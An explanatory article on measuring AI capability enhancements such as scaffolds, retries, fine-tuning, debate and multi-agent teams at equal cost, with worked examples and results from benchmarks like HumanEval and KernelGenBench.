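# Comparing AI capability enhancements at equal cost

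## What is a capability enhancement, and what does using one cost?

A capability enhancement is a change to an AI model, made after its initial training, that improves its performance on some task. Examples include connecting the model to a web browser and allowing it ten tries at a problem instead of one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called such changes "post-training enhancements" and surveyed more than a dozen of them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from work done after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and training runs. Most enhancements also make each task cost more. Comparing systems at equal cost is a way to find out how much of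 an improvement came from the enhancement and how much from the extra spending.

"Model" here means a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens of English is roughly 750 words. The model gets its general abilities from pre-training, which runs for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it uses is inference compute (many papers write "test-time compute"). An attempt is one complete try at one task, from the instructions to a submitted answer, however many times the surrounding software calls the model. The baseline in a comparison is the same model without the enhancement under test.

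### The main kinds

Prompting takes the least work to set up. Someone rewrites the instructions, adds a few solved examples, or asks the model to work step by step. Tools are programs the model can use, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model as new input.

That ordinary software is part of the scaffold (also called a "harness"), the program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory. A model that works towards a goal over many steps in a scaffold is called an agent. The same model's scores can differ widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under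 Claude Code, the coding agent made by the model's developer, Anthropic.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on much less data than pre-training used. With longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. With repeated attempts, the system runs the same task several times and submits one of the results, such as the most common answer.

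The kinds of enhancement overlap, and the boundaries between them have moved. Davidson and colleagues classified step-by-step reasoning as prompting. Developers have since begun training models to reason at length, so longer reasoning now adds to training costs as well as running costs.

### One-time cost and cost per task

Building an enhancement costs something once, and using it can cost something on every task. Davidson and colleagues estimated both for each technique in their survey. They expressed the one-time cost as a share of the computation that went into pre-training, and the running cost as a multiple of what the model spent on a task without the enhancement. Some of their estimates:

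| Enhancement | One-time cost (share of pre-training compute) | Inference cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | about 10% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | none | 5 to 50 |
| A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold, on coding problems | none | about 80 |
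| A search through a tree of partial solutions | none | 100 |
| 100 candidate answers, ranked by a trained verifier | about 0.05% | 200 |

Fine-tuning has an upfront cost, while nearly every other enhancement in the table adds to the cost of each task. The estimates cover only computation, not the labour of designing and testing an enhancement. They are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. The multiple of 1 for the web browser looks low by present standards, because an agent that browses now tends to make many model calls.

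How much a one-time cost matters depends on how many tasks share it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. A one-time cost of 1% of that, or $500,000, comes to 50 cents a task over a million tasks and $50,000 a task over ten. The running cost, by contrast, recurs with every task. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the one-time cost matters more to someone who wants to demonstrate a capability, and the inference cost more to someone who deploys the system at scale. A user who downloads a scaffold that somebody else built and published pays almost nothing beyond the running cost.

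### Why a scaffold multiplies the bill

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a scaffold making its twentieth call on a task has to send the instructions and tool descriptions again, along with the record of the previous nineteen steps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, traced the cost differences between scaffolds to the size of the fixed preamble sent with every step, the amount of history kept, and the number of steps. The preamble was 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold.

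Total input grows faster than the number of steps because the model processes the preamble and the accumulated history again at each step. With a 7,000-token preamble and 1,000 tokens added to the history per step, the model has processed about 1.6 million input tokens after 50 steps, although the history itself is only 50,000 tokens long. After 100 steps the total is about 5.7 million, more than three times as much.

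Real use follows the same pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their own daily work. Each user request led to 8.8 model calls on average, but a few very long runs raise that average. The median request needed one call after the first, and one request in a hundred needed 86 or more. The median call took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and 875 new tokens, and produced 214 tokens.

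The dollar cost depends on the type of token. Output is the most expensive because the model generates it one token at a time. Fresh input costs less, and history that the provider has already processed and stored (cached) is cheapest, at about a tenth of the price of fresh input. For recent Claude Opus models, Zhu and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $25 for output, $5 for fresh input and $0.50 for cached history. At those prices, the median call costs about 6 cents for the history and around half a cent each for the new input and the output. Across all their logs, repeated history made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. New input makes up a larger share of the total than of the median call, partly because the stored history can expire while the user is reading or thinking, and the provider then has to process it again.

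Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured eight models working as agents on 500 software-repair tasks. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code.

The cost of using a scaffold also depends on how the model behaves in it, so a cost figure that doesn't name the model means little. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 hard repair tasks, twice in each scaffold. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan under Claude Code and 1.36 yuan under OpenCode. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts under Claude Code and 36 of 90 under OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, despite that scaffold's tiny preamble, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.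 *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all of them.

### Budgets, attempts and checkers

To control spending, an evaluator sets a token budget, the largest number of tokens that a system may use on one task. Whether input tokens count towards this budget matters a lot for agents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counted input, output and reasoning tokens together and allowed 5 to 30 million per attempt in its main experiments. If each call used 120,000 tokens, the median in Zhu and colleagues' data, 10 million tokens would cover only about 83 calls.

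A budget is the most a run may spend, and a run can spend less. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. But runs often get expensive because they are going badly. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that a higher budget cannot help, and an evaluator has to vary the budget itself to find out.

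There are two basic ways to spend a budget. Serial spending puts all of it into one long attempt, which gives an agent room to explore and fix its mistakes. Parallel spending divides it among several independent attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an explanation for general readers, notes that this raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

Two standard measures of success are pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@1 on that task is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%.

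The higher figure is useful in practice only to someone who can pick out the right answer. A checker is anything that can tell correct answers from wrong ones, such as a unit test for code or a verifier for formal proofs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without a checker, a correct answer may appear among the candidates without improving the final answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested their models with and without this kind of feedback. In one condition the system told the model whether each submission was right, and in the other it said only that it had saved the answer.

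### The problem with an unequal comparison

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a new scaffold, at $1.00 a task, and 40% without it, at $0.10. We can't tell how much of the 20-point gain is due to the scaffold without knowing the baseline's score at $1.00. With ten times the money, the baseline could reason for longer, or make ten attempts and submit the best one it can identify. If it then scored 58%, the scaffold would account for only 2 points of the gain. If it still scored 40%, the scaffold would account for all 20. If it scored 65%, the money would be better spent on the baseline than on the scaffold.

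*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two versions of one agent that differed in a single instruction. The new instruction encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, the mean score rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The instruction cost almost nothing to write, but the token cost of playing also rose. The score may have risen because the agent made better use of what it knew or because it worked for longer, and Rodionov states that his experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

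How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. One purpose is to show that a method, such as a new scaffold, adds something beyond the money spent on it, which requires giving the baseline the same budget.

The other purpose is to estimate what someone could do with the model. An evaluator who worries about cyberattacks, for example, starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. The evaluator then needs the best score that such an actor could reach with those resources, whether through cleverness or spending. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at low budgets bear on misuse by people with fewer resources.

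The same numbers can therefore be enough to answer one question but not the other. If the baseline in the example also scored 60% at $1.00, none of that score could be credited to the scaffold, but anyone with a dollar to spend per task could still get 60%.

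## How is a gain measured at equal cost, and in which unit?

To measure a gain at equal cost, an evaluator needs each system's score at each level of spending. The evaluator can compare those scores in several ways, which can rank the same systems differently. The unit also matters, because a system that uses few tokens may still be expensive in dollars or slow to run. An invented example with simple numbers shows these differences.

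Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a checker is available for each. A single call to the baseline costs $0.10. With one call per task, the baseline always solves 30 tasks, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the other 50, so its average score is 40. A scaffold around the same model costs $1.00 per task and solves 60 tasks, namely the 50 that the baseline solves at least sometimes and 10 that it never solves.

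### Four measures of one gain

The equal-budget gain is the difference in score when both systems may spend the same amount per task:

equal-budget gain at B = S_enhanced(B) − S_baseline(B)

Here S(B) is the score that a system reaches with a budget of B. The scaffold scores 20 points more than a single call, but its budget is ten times as large. With $1.00 a task, the baseline can try each task up to ten times and stop as soon as the checker accepts an answer. It solves the 30 easy tasks on the first try and nearly all of the 20 uncertain ones within ten, because each try has an even chance of success and the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. Its score rises to about 50, so the equal-budget gain is 10 points.

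The baseline doesn't use its whole budget on every task. The easy tasks take one call each, the uncertain ones take two on average, and the impossible ones use all ten. That makes about 570 calls, which cost $57 in total, or a mean of $0.57 per task.

The budget multiplier fixes the score instead and compares the spending:

budget multiplier at s = B_baseline(s) ÷ B_enhanced(s)

B(s) is the smallest budget with which a system reaches score s. At a score of 60 the multiplier is infinite, because no number of retries takes the baseline past 50. The multiplier is finite only at scores both systems can reach. Suppose a better prompt lifted the model to 45 at $0.10 a task. The baseline needs two tries to reach 45, so the multiplier is 2. If the prompt lifted the model to 49 instead, the baseline would need five tries and the multiplier would be 5. Each further try solves half as many new tasks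 as the one before, so the multiplier climbs steeply as the score approaches the baseline's ceiling, and a gain of a few points can produce a very large multiplier.

Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. For the systems in the example, it looks like this:

| System | Tasks solved | Mean cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one call | 40 | $0.10 | $0.25 |
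| Baseline, up to four tries | 49 | $0.27 | $0.55 |
| Baseline, up to ten tries | 50 | $0.57 | $1.14 |
| Scaffold | 60 | $1.00 | $1.67 |

The Pareto frontier contains every system for which no other is both cheaper and at least as accurate. All four systems in the table are on it. A scaffold that solved 48 tasks at $0.80 each would not be on the frontier, because four tries with the baseline solve slightly more tasks for a third of the money.

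A frontier also depends on which systems people think to plot. With a checker, one can call the baseline once on every task and send only the 60 failures to the scaffold. This costs $70 ($10 for the baseline and $60 for the scaffold) and still solves 60 tasks, so running the scaffold on every task, for $100, is no longer on the frontier.

The lowest-scoring system in the table, a single call, has the best cost per success because it solves the easy tasks and spends little on the impossible ones. The scaffold costs $90 more and solves 20 more tasks, which is $4.50 for each extra success. Someone who has an unlimited supply of similar tasks and only wants many of them done has no reason to spend the extra money, but it is well worth spending for someone who needs one particular task done, if that task is among the 10 that only the scaffold can solve.

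The equal-budget gain is useful when the budget per task is fixed and the choice is how to spend it. The budget multiplier is useful for finding how far extra spending can replace the enhancement in reaching a certain level of performance. In the example, extra spending can replace the scaffold up to a score of about 50, but not beyond it. The Pareto frontier excludes systems that would be a bad choice for any buyer and leaves buyers to choose among the rest.

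### Cost per success, problem by problem

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define cost per success for each problem separately. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then

cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

because the first correct answer takes 1/R independent attempts on average. In the example, the baseline's cost-of-pass is $0.10 on an easy task, $0.20 on an uncertain one and infinite on an impossible one. The mean of these over all 100 tasks is infinite, whereas total spending divided by total successes came to $0.25. Both calculations are correct, but the $0.25 conceals the fact that half of the tasks are out of the baseline's reach at any price.

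To keep the mean finite, Erol and colleagues add a human expert who can solve every problem for a known fee, then take the cheapest available option for each problem. They call the result the frontier cost-of-pass. Suppose the expert in the example charges $5 a task. The mean is then $2.57 a task with the baseline and the expert, $2.60 with the scaffold and the expert, and $2.17 with all three. Adding the scaffold to the baseline saves 40 cents a task, but replacing the baseline with the scaffold saves nothing. These figures assume that someone knows in advance which option to use for each task. Real users often have to find out by trying, and they pay for the failed attempts.

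Erol and colleagues applied the measure to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. Which model was cheapest depended heavily on the kind of problem. For adding two-digit numbers, the frontier cost was $0.000048 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019, about 400 times as much, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, it was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and only $2.85 with o1, mostly because the expert had to solve the problems the small model couldn't.

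The cost-of-pass paper also tested whether some common enhancements lowered the frontier cost for the six models without built-in reasoning. Majority voting with three or four votes did not lower it on any of the six datasets. This follows from the definition of cost-of-pass. Taking k votes costs about k times as much as one answer. The vote can succeed only if at least one of the k answers is right, which is at most k times as likely as one answer being right. The cost divided by the success rate, C ÷ R, therefore can't fall. People use voting mainly when they have no checker and can't retry until an answer passes, and cost-of-pass doesn't measure how much voting helps in that situation.

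Enhancements that do more than repeat an attempt can lower the frontier cost. Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, reduced it by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 6.7% on a test of social bias. It saved nothing on the other four datasets. TALE-EP, in which the model estimates how many tokens a problem needs and then uses that estimate as a budget, saved 66.6% on primary-school mathematics and 50% on GPQA Diamond. It saved only 0.2% on the competition-level problems of MATH-500.

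None of these calculations includes the one-time cost of an enhancement. A one-time cost of F dollars, spread over N tasks, adds F/N dollars to the cost of each task. Suppose tuning the scaffold in the example cost $500. Over 100 tasks, that adds $5.00 to the $1.00 running cost of each task, and the cost per success rises from $1.67 to $10.00. Over 10,000 tasks, it adds 5 cents, and the cost per success is $1.75. For a fair comparison, the baseline's budget should also rise by F/N per task. In this example, the extra money wouldn't improve the baseline's score, so the equal-budget gain stays at 10 points.

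### Converting a gain into training compute

Each of the measures so far applies to a single benchmark. Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare enhancements that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks, where 5 points on one might be a much bigger improvement than 5 points on another. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

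Evaluators measure the score of a model trained with compute C, both with and without the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C, a multiplier on training compute.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks covering factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training took 20 times as much compute as Toolformer's. Since GPT-3 did worse, they put the compute-equivalent gain above 20. Most of their estimates are lower bounds like this one, because they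 worked from published results.

Compute-equivalent gain doesn't hold inference cost equal, so it has to be read together with the inference multiples that Davidson and colleagues list separately. Toolformer has a gain above 20 and an inference multiple of 1. Ranking 100 candidate answers with a verifier has a similar gain, above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but a multiple of 200. In the 100-task example, this method would compare the scaffold at $1.00 a task with a larger model making one ordinary call, and would not test the original model with the extra 90 cents of compute.

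The gain also varies widely with the benchmark. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 on instruction following, above 130 on some other language tests, and none on many more. Extra pre-training improves instruction following so little that matching fine-tuning would take an enormous amount of it. As with the budget multiplier, a very large gain may mean only that the alternative use of the budget has little effect.

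Summaries have tended to omit these qualifications. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized Davidson and colleagues' review of 16 methods in one sentence, saying that enhancements generally require less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and improve capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. It left out the compute used at inference. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and thought the figures were informative only when taken together.

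Those estimates cover techniques and models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published later by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by a factor on the order of 10. But o1 also writes much more before it answers, so some of that gain requires extra compute on every question.

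Experiments can measure compute-equivalent gain more directly, by training models with and without a change. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did this for improvements to the training algorithm, using a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. It compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error with and without the change. This method avoids comparing models that differ in many respects at once. However, the model was very small, and some improvements may be worth more, or less, in a large one.

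### Tokens, dollars or hours

Tokens are easy to count, and an evaluator can enforce a token budget exactly. They are a good unit for comparing two scaffolds around one model. Token counts can be misleading across models, because each developer's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the same text differently, and because a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. A total also doesn't show how many of the tokens came from the cache at a fraction of the price.

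In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) recorded both token use and dollar cost for one small software job. The agent had to find a bug report in an online code repository, create a separate branch of the code, apply and commit a supplied patch, submit the change for review and count the files in a folder. The researchers ran the job in seven scaffolds with five models, though not in every combination, and checked the repository rather than relying on the agent's account. Agents completed the job in 40 of 46 runs. Because most runs succeeded, the cost ratio between two scaffolds approximates a budget multiplier at a fixed score.

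The median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal scaffold, 260,170 in Claude Code, and 288,808 in qwen-code, about 20 times as many as in pi. But Claude Code was the most expensive in dollars, at $0.33 a run, compared with $0.12 for qwen-code and a little over 1 cent for pi. The order changed because the scaffolds ran different mixes of models, and only Claude Code ran Sonnet 5, the most expensive model in the study. Alier Forment and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the scaffolds by token use.

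Median output across the seven scaffolds ranged from 824 to 1,367 tokens, so a budget that counted only output would have made them look almost equally expensive.

The same study shows how much the cost of a run depends on the price list. The table gives the median cost of a completed run for each model, both at list prices and with a 90% discount on cached input, which is close to what the commercial providers in the study charge.

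| Model | Input tokens | Cost at list prices | Cost with cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 134,618 | $0.0141 | $0.0035 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97,890 | $0.0339 | $0.0339 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 91,409 | $0.1053 | $0.0311 |
| GLM-5.2 | 102,031 | $0.1243 | $0.0178 |
| Sonnet 5 | 389,516 | $0.8022 | $0.1405 |

Luna used almost 50% more tokens than Terra but cost about a seventh as much. GLM-5.2 cost more than Terra at list prices but less after the discount for cached input. Qwen's cost stayed the same only because its server didn't report how much of the input it had cached.

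These dollar figures are calculations, and nobody paid exactly those amounts. Alier Forment and colleagues priced every run at rates taken on 3 August 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, even for the two models they ran on their own machines. List prices include a profit margin or loss that outsiders can't see. Some customers pay less, and prices change over time. The researchers also used Claude Code to build and analyse the study, and those sessions took in 1.66 billion input tokens under a subscription. They gave no dollar figure for that work because they hadn't paid per token.

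Unlike tokens, dollars can cover everything a task needs. Erol and colleagues' method adds charges for outside services, such as a paid search tool, to the cost of the tokens. Dollars also allow a comparison with wages. An evaluator can keep most of the benefits of both units by publishing the counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens with a dated price list. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at other prices. Rodionov used a compromise, "cost tokens", a sum in which input and output tokens have different weights.

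Time matters when there is a deadline, but it is a poor measure of spending. In the 100-task example, making ten calls in parallel takes about as long as making one. Making the calls one at a time and stopping at the first correct answer costs an average of $0.57 a task, while making all ten at once costs $1.00 a task for the same 50 successes.

Two systems can also rank differently by tokens than by hours, as in *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or similar chip. The benchmark includes 210 kernels to write. The scaffold AKO4all, running Claude Opus 4.6, used 904 million tokens and took 83 hours. AutoKernel, running MiniMax M-2.5, used 508 million tokens and took 105 hours. AKO4all therefore used almost 80% more tokens, but AutoKernel took about a quarter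 longer. The two scaffolds ran different models, so neither difference isolates the effect of the scaffold.

AKO4all and Claude Code can be compared more directly, because Zang and colleagues ran both with Opus 4.6. Claude Code used 263 million tokens and 33 hours to produce correct kernels for 87% of the operations, while AKO4all produced them for 83%. Zang and colleagues treat gaps of under 5 points as uncertain because they ran most agents only once. AKO4all used 5.20 million tokens per correct kernel, and Claude Code used 1.45 million.

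However, AKO4all keeps trying to make a kernel faster after the kernel already works. If a success must be correct and also run at more than 80% of the speed of the existing professional version, AKO4all succeeded on 65% of the operations and Claude Code on 51%. By that standard, AKO4all used about 6.6 million tokens per success and Claude Code used about 2.5 million. AKO4all still used more, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.6.

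*KernelGenBench* adds up the time spent on each kernel, although many kernels were in progress at once, so nobody had to wait 105 hours for a result. Time also depends on the hardware the kernels are written for. On a subset of 110 operations, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took 9 hours for NVIDIA chips and 18 hours for chips from a manufacturer that Zang and colleagues don't name. Token use also roughly doubled, from 84 million to 173 million, partly because of errors in compiling and running code on the less familiar chips. Measuring in tokens instead of hours therefore wouldn't have removed the effect of the hardware.

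### Caps, averages and failed runs

"The same budget" can mean the same cap or the same average spending. In the 100-task example, both systems had a cap of $1.00, but the baseline spent $0.57 on average. To spend $1.00 on average, it would need a cap of between 18 and 19 tries. Nearly all of the extra tries would go to tasks it never solves, so the gain is 10 points under either definition. On a real benchmark, the baseline usually has a small chance of solving some of the tasks, so extra tries would raise its score and the two definitions would give different gains.

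*KernelGenBench* capped each kernel at 30 minutes, and the systems used very different amounts of that time. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged about 9 minutes per kernel. AutoKernel's 105 hours equal 210 times the 30-minute cap, so it must have used almost all of the allowed time on almost every kernel.

Systems with the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Zang and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 write kernels directly, with up to five tries and no information about why a try had failed. It solved 57% of the operations, 30 percentage points fewer than in Claude Code. Each try could produce at most 16,384 tokens, or about 82,000 for all five. In Claude Code, the same model used an average of 1.25 million tokens per kernel. Both systems kept to the 30-minute limit, but the 30-point difference doesn't measure the gain at an equal token budget. Measuring that would require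 letting the direct method keep trying until it had used as many tokens as Claude Code.

Average spending has its own drawback, because it depends partly on how well the system does. In Rodionov's tests on the ARC-AGI-3 games, four versions of an agent ranked in the same order by mean score and by mean cost, for each model and setting. Some of the extra cost may be a result of the higher scores rather than their cause, because an agent that completes a level goes on to spend more on the next one, while an agent that gets stuck may already have stopped. A cap set in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a run turns out.

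Failed runs can also be longer than successful ones, as in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In Alier Forment and colleagues' study, too, the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. They leave failed runs out of their cost figures for each scaffold, on the grounds that a job that wasn't done has no price. Zang and colleagues include failures by dividing all the tokens a system used by the number of kernels it got right. Whether failures are included can change a result considerably. In the 100-task example, the baseline with ten tries spends about $7 on the 50 tasks it solves and $50 on the 50 it doesn't, so its cost per success is $1.14 with failures included and 14 cents without them.

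Alier Forment and colleagues report the cost of failed runs separately. They ran five of the scaffolds with ordinary command-line programs and again with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving the model descriptions of the operations an outside service offers. In each setup, three of 19 runs failed. The failures accounted for 12.9% of the money spent on the MCP runs and 2.2% of the money spent on the others. With only three failures in each setup, one costly run can change these percentages substantially.

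One such run failed because the researchers had entered a password incorrectly in a configuration file, so the service rejected every request from the agent. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the fault, and nothing in the cost or the score suggested it. With that run counted as a failure, the wasted share of the MCP spending was above 40%. The researchers corrected the password and repeated the run three times, and the agent completed the job each time.

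## How much of a scaffold's gain remains when the baseline gets the same budget?

By early 2024, the developers of several coding agents had reported record scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three of these agents, recorded their costs, and compared them with much simpler ways of spending money on the same models. They knew of no earlier paper that had tested a complex agent against such baselines on HumanEval. Other researchers have run similar tests on self-repair, debate, teams of agents and web agents. Some gains disappeared when the baseline had a comparable budget, while others shrank or remained.

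### Gains that vanished

The three agents all write a program, run it on tests and try to improve it if it fails. In Reflexion, the model first writes an explanation of what went wrong. LDB follows the program's execution step by step to find the fault. LATS searches through a tree of alternative programs. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with a single call to the model and with three baselines that involve no reflection or planning:

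- Retry calls the same model up to five times and stops as soon as a program passes the example tests supplied with the problem.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. It is 0 on the first try, 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, which makes a later try more likely to differ from the failed ones.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 for as long as the programs keep failing.

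The table gives the mean of five runs, at April 2024 prices.

| System | Accuracy | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB scored 3.7 points more than a single call but only 0.1 points more than warming, at 2.6 times warming's cost. That 0.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. LATS and Reflexion both scored lower than a single call, and LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming. Escalation fell short of GPT-4 alone because the weaker models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests but failed the tests used for scoring. It still did better than LDB with GPT-3.5, which scored 80.2% for $0.63.

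One version of LDB, which used GPT-4 to write the programs and GPT-3.5 to debug them, was cheaper than warming and scored 91.0% for $2.19. But sending a random 88% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation could score about 92% for the same money. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such mixtures when they draw the Pareto frontier.

HumanEval left little room for improvement, since a single call to GPT-4 already solved all but about 17 of the problems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection and debugging might help on harder programming tasks, but they argue that the published HumanEval scores were no evidence for these methods, because trying again worked as well.

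Research on debate between copies of a model had the same problem a year earlier. In a debate, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) found that three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds reasoned better than one copy answering alone. Majority voting is a simpler way to use several copies, in which they never communicate and the most common answer is selected.

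*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared debate and voting on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. A debate among three copies of a model scored slightly higher than a vote among three answers. But each copy in a debate answers more than once, so three copies produce six answers after one round of revision. When the vote used as many answers as the debate, voting scored significantly higher.

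Unlike voting, debate can sometimes reach the right answer when every copy starts with a wrong one, and the original debate paper describes problems where this happened. However, copies can also talk one another out of right answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured this with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the share of questions on which at least one copy had the right answer fell from 93% to 91% during the debate. It rose to 94% when each copy reviewed its own answer without seeing the others. The debate still scored 90%, compared with 85% for a single copy, but it used 21,472 tokens per question instead of 1,473. A vote among 14 separate answers would have used about as many tokens as the debate.

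Debate is only one way to organise a team. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. They capped thinking tokens, which include intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call, while a team had to divide it among its members. In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In an ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge chooses among the answers. In a team with roles, two members try to answer the question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.

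The table gives average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Team with roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
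| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Most teams outscored the single agent at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average, though by less than a point at the top two budgets. Teams still won some individual comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder benchmark and the single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to start by considering several interpretations raised its score to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens a single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

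The models didn't have to use their full budgets, and teams tended to use more tokens than single agents. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 260 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 530 in a sequential team. The single agent still answered 33.1% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 28.7% for the team. The teams also processed extra prompts and messages that the budget didn't count.

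Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that one member of a team passes to the next. Since the team produces M from C, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

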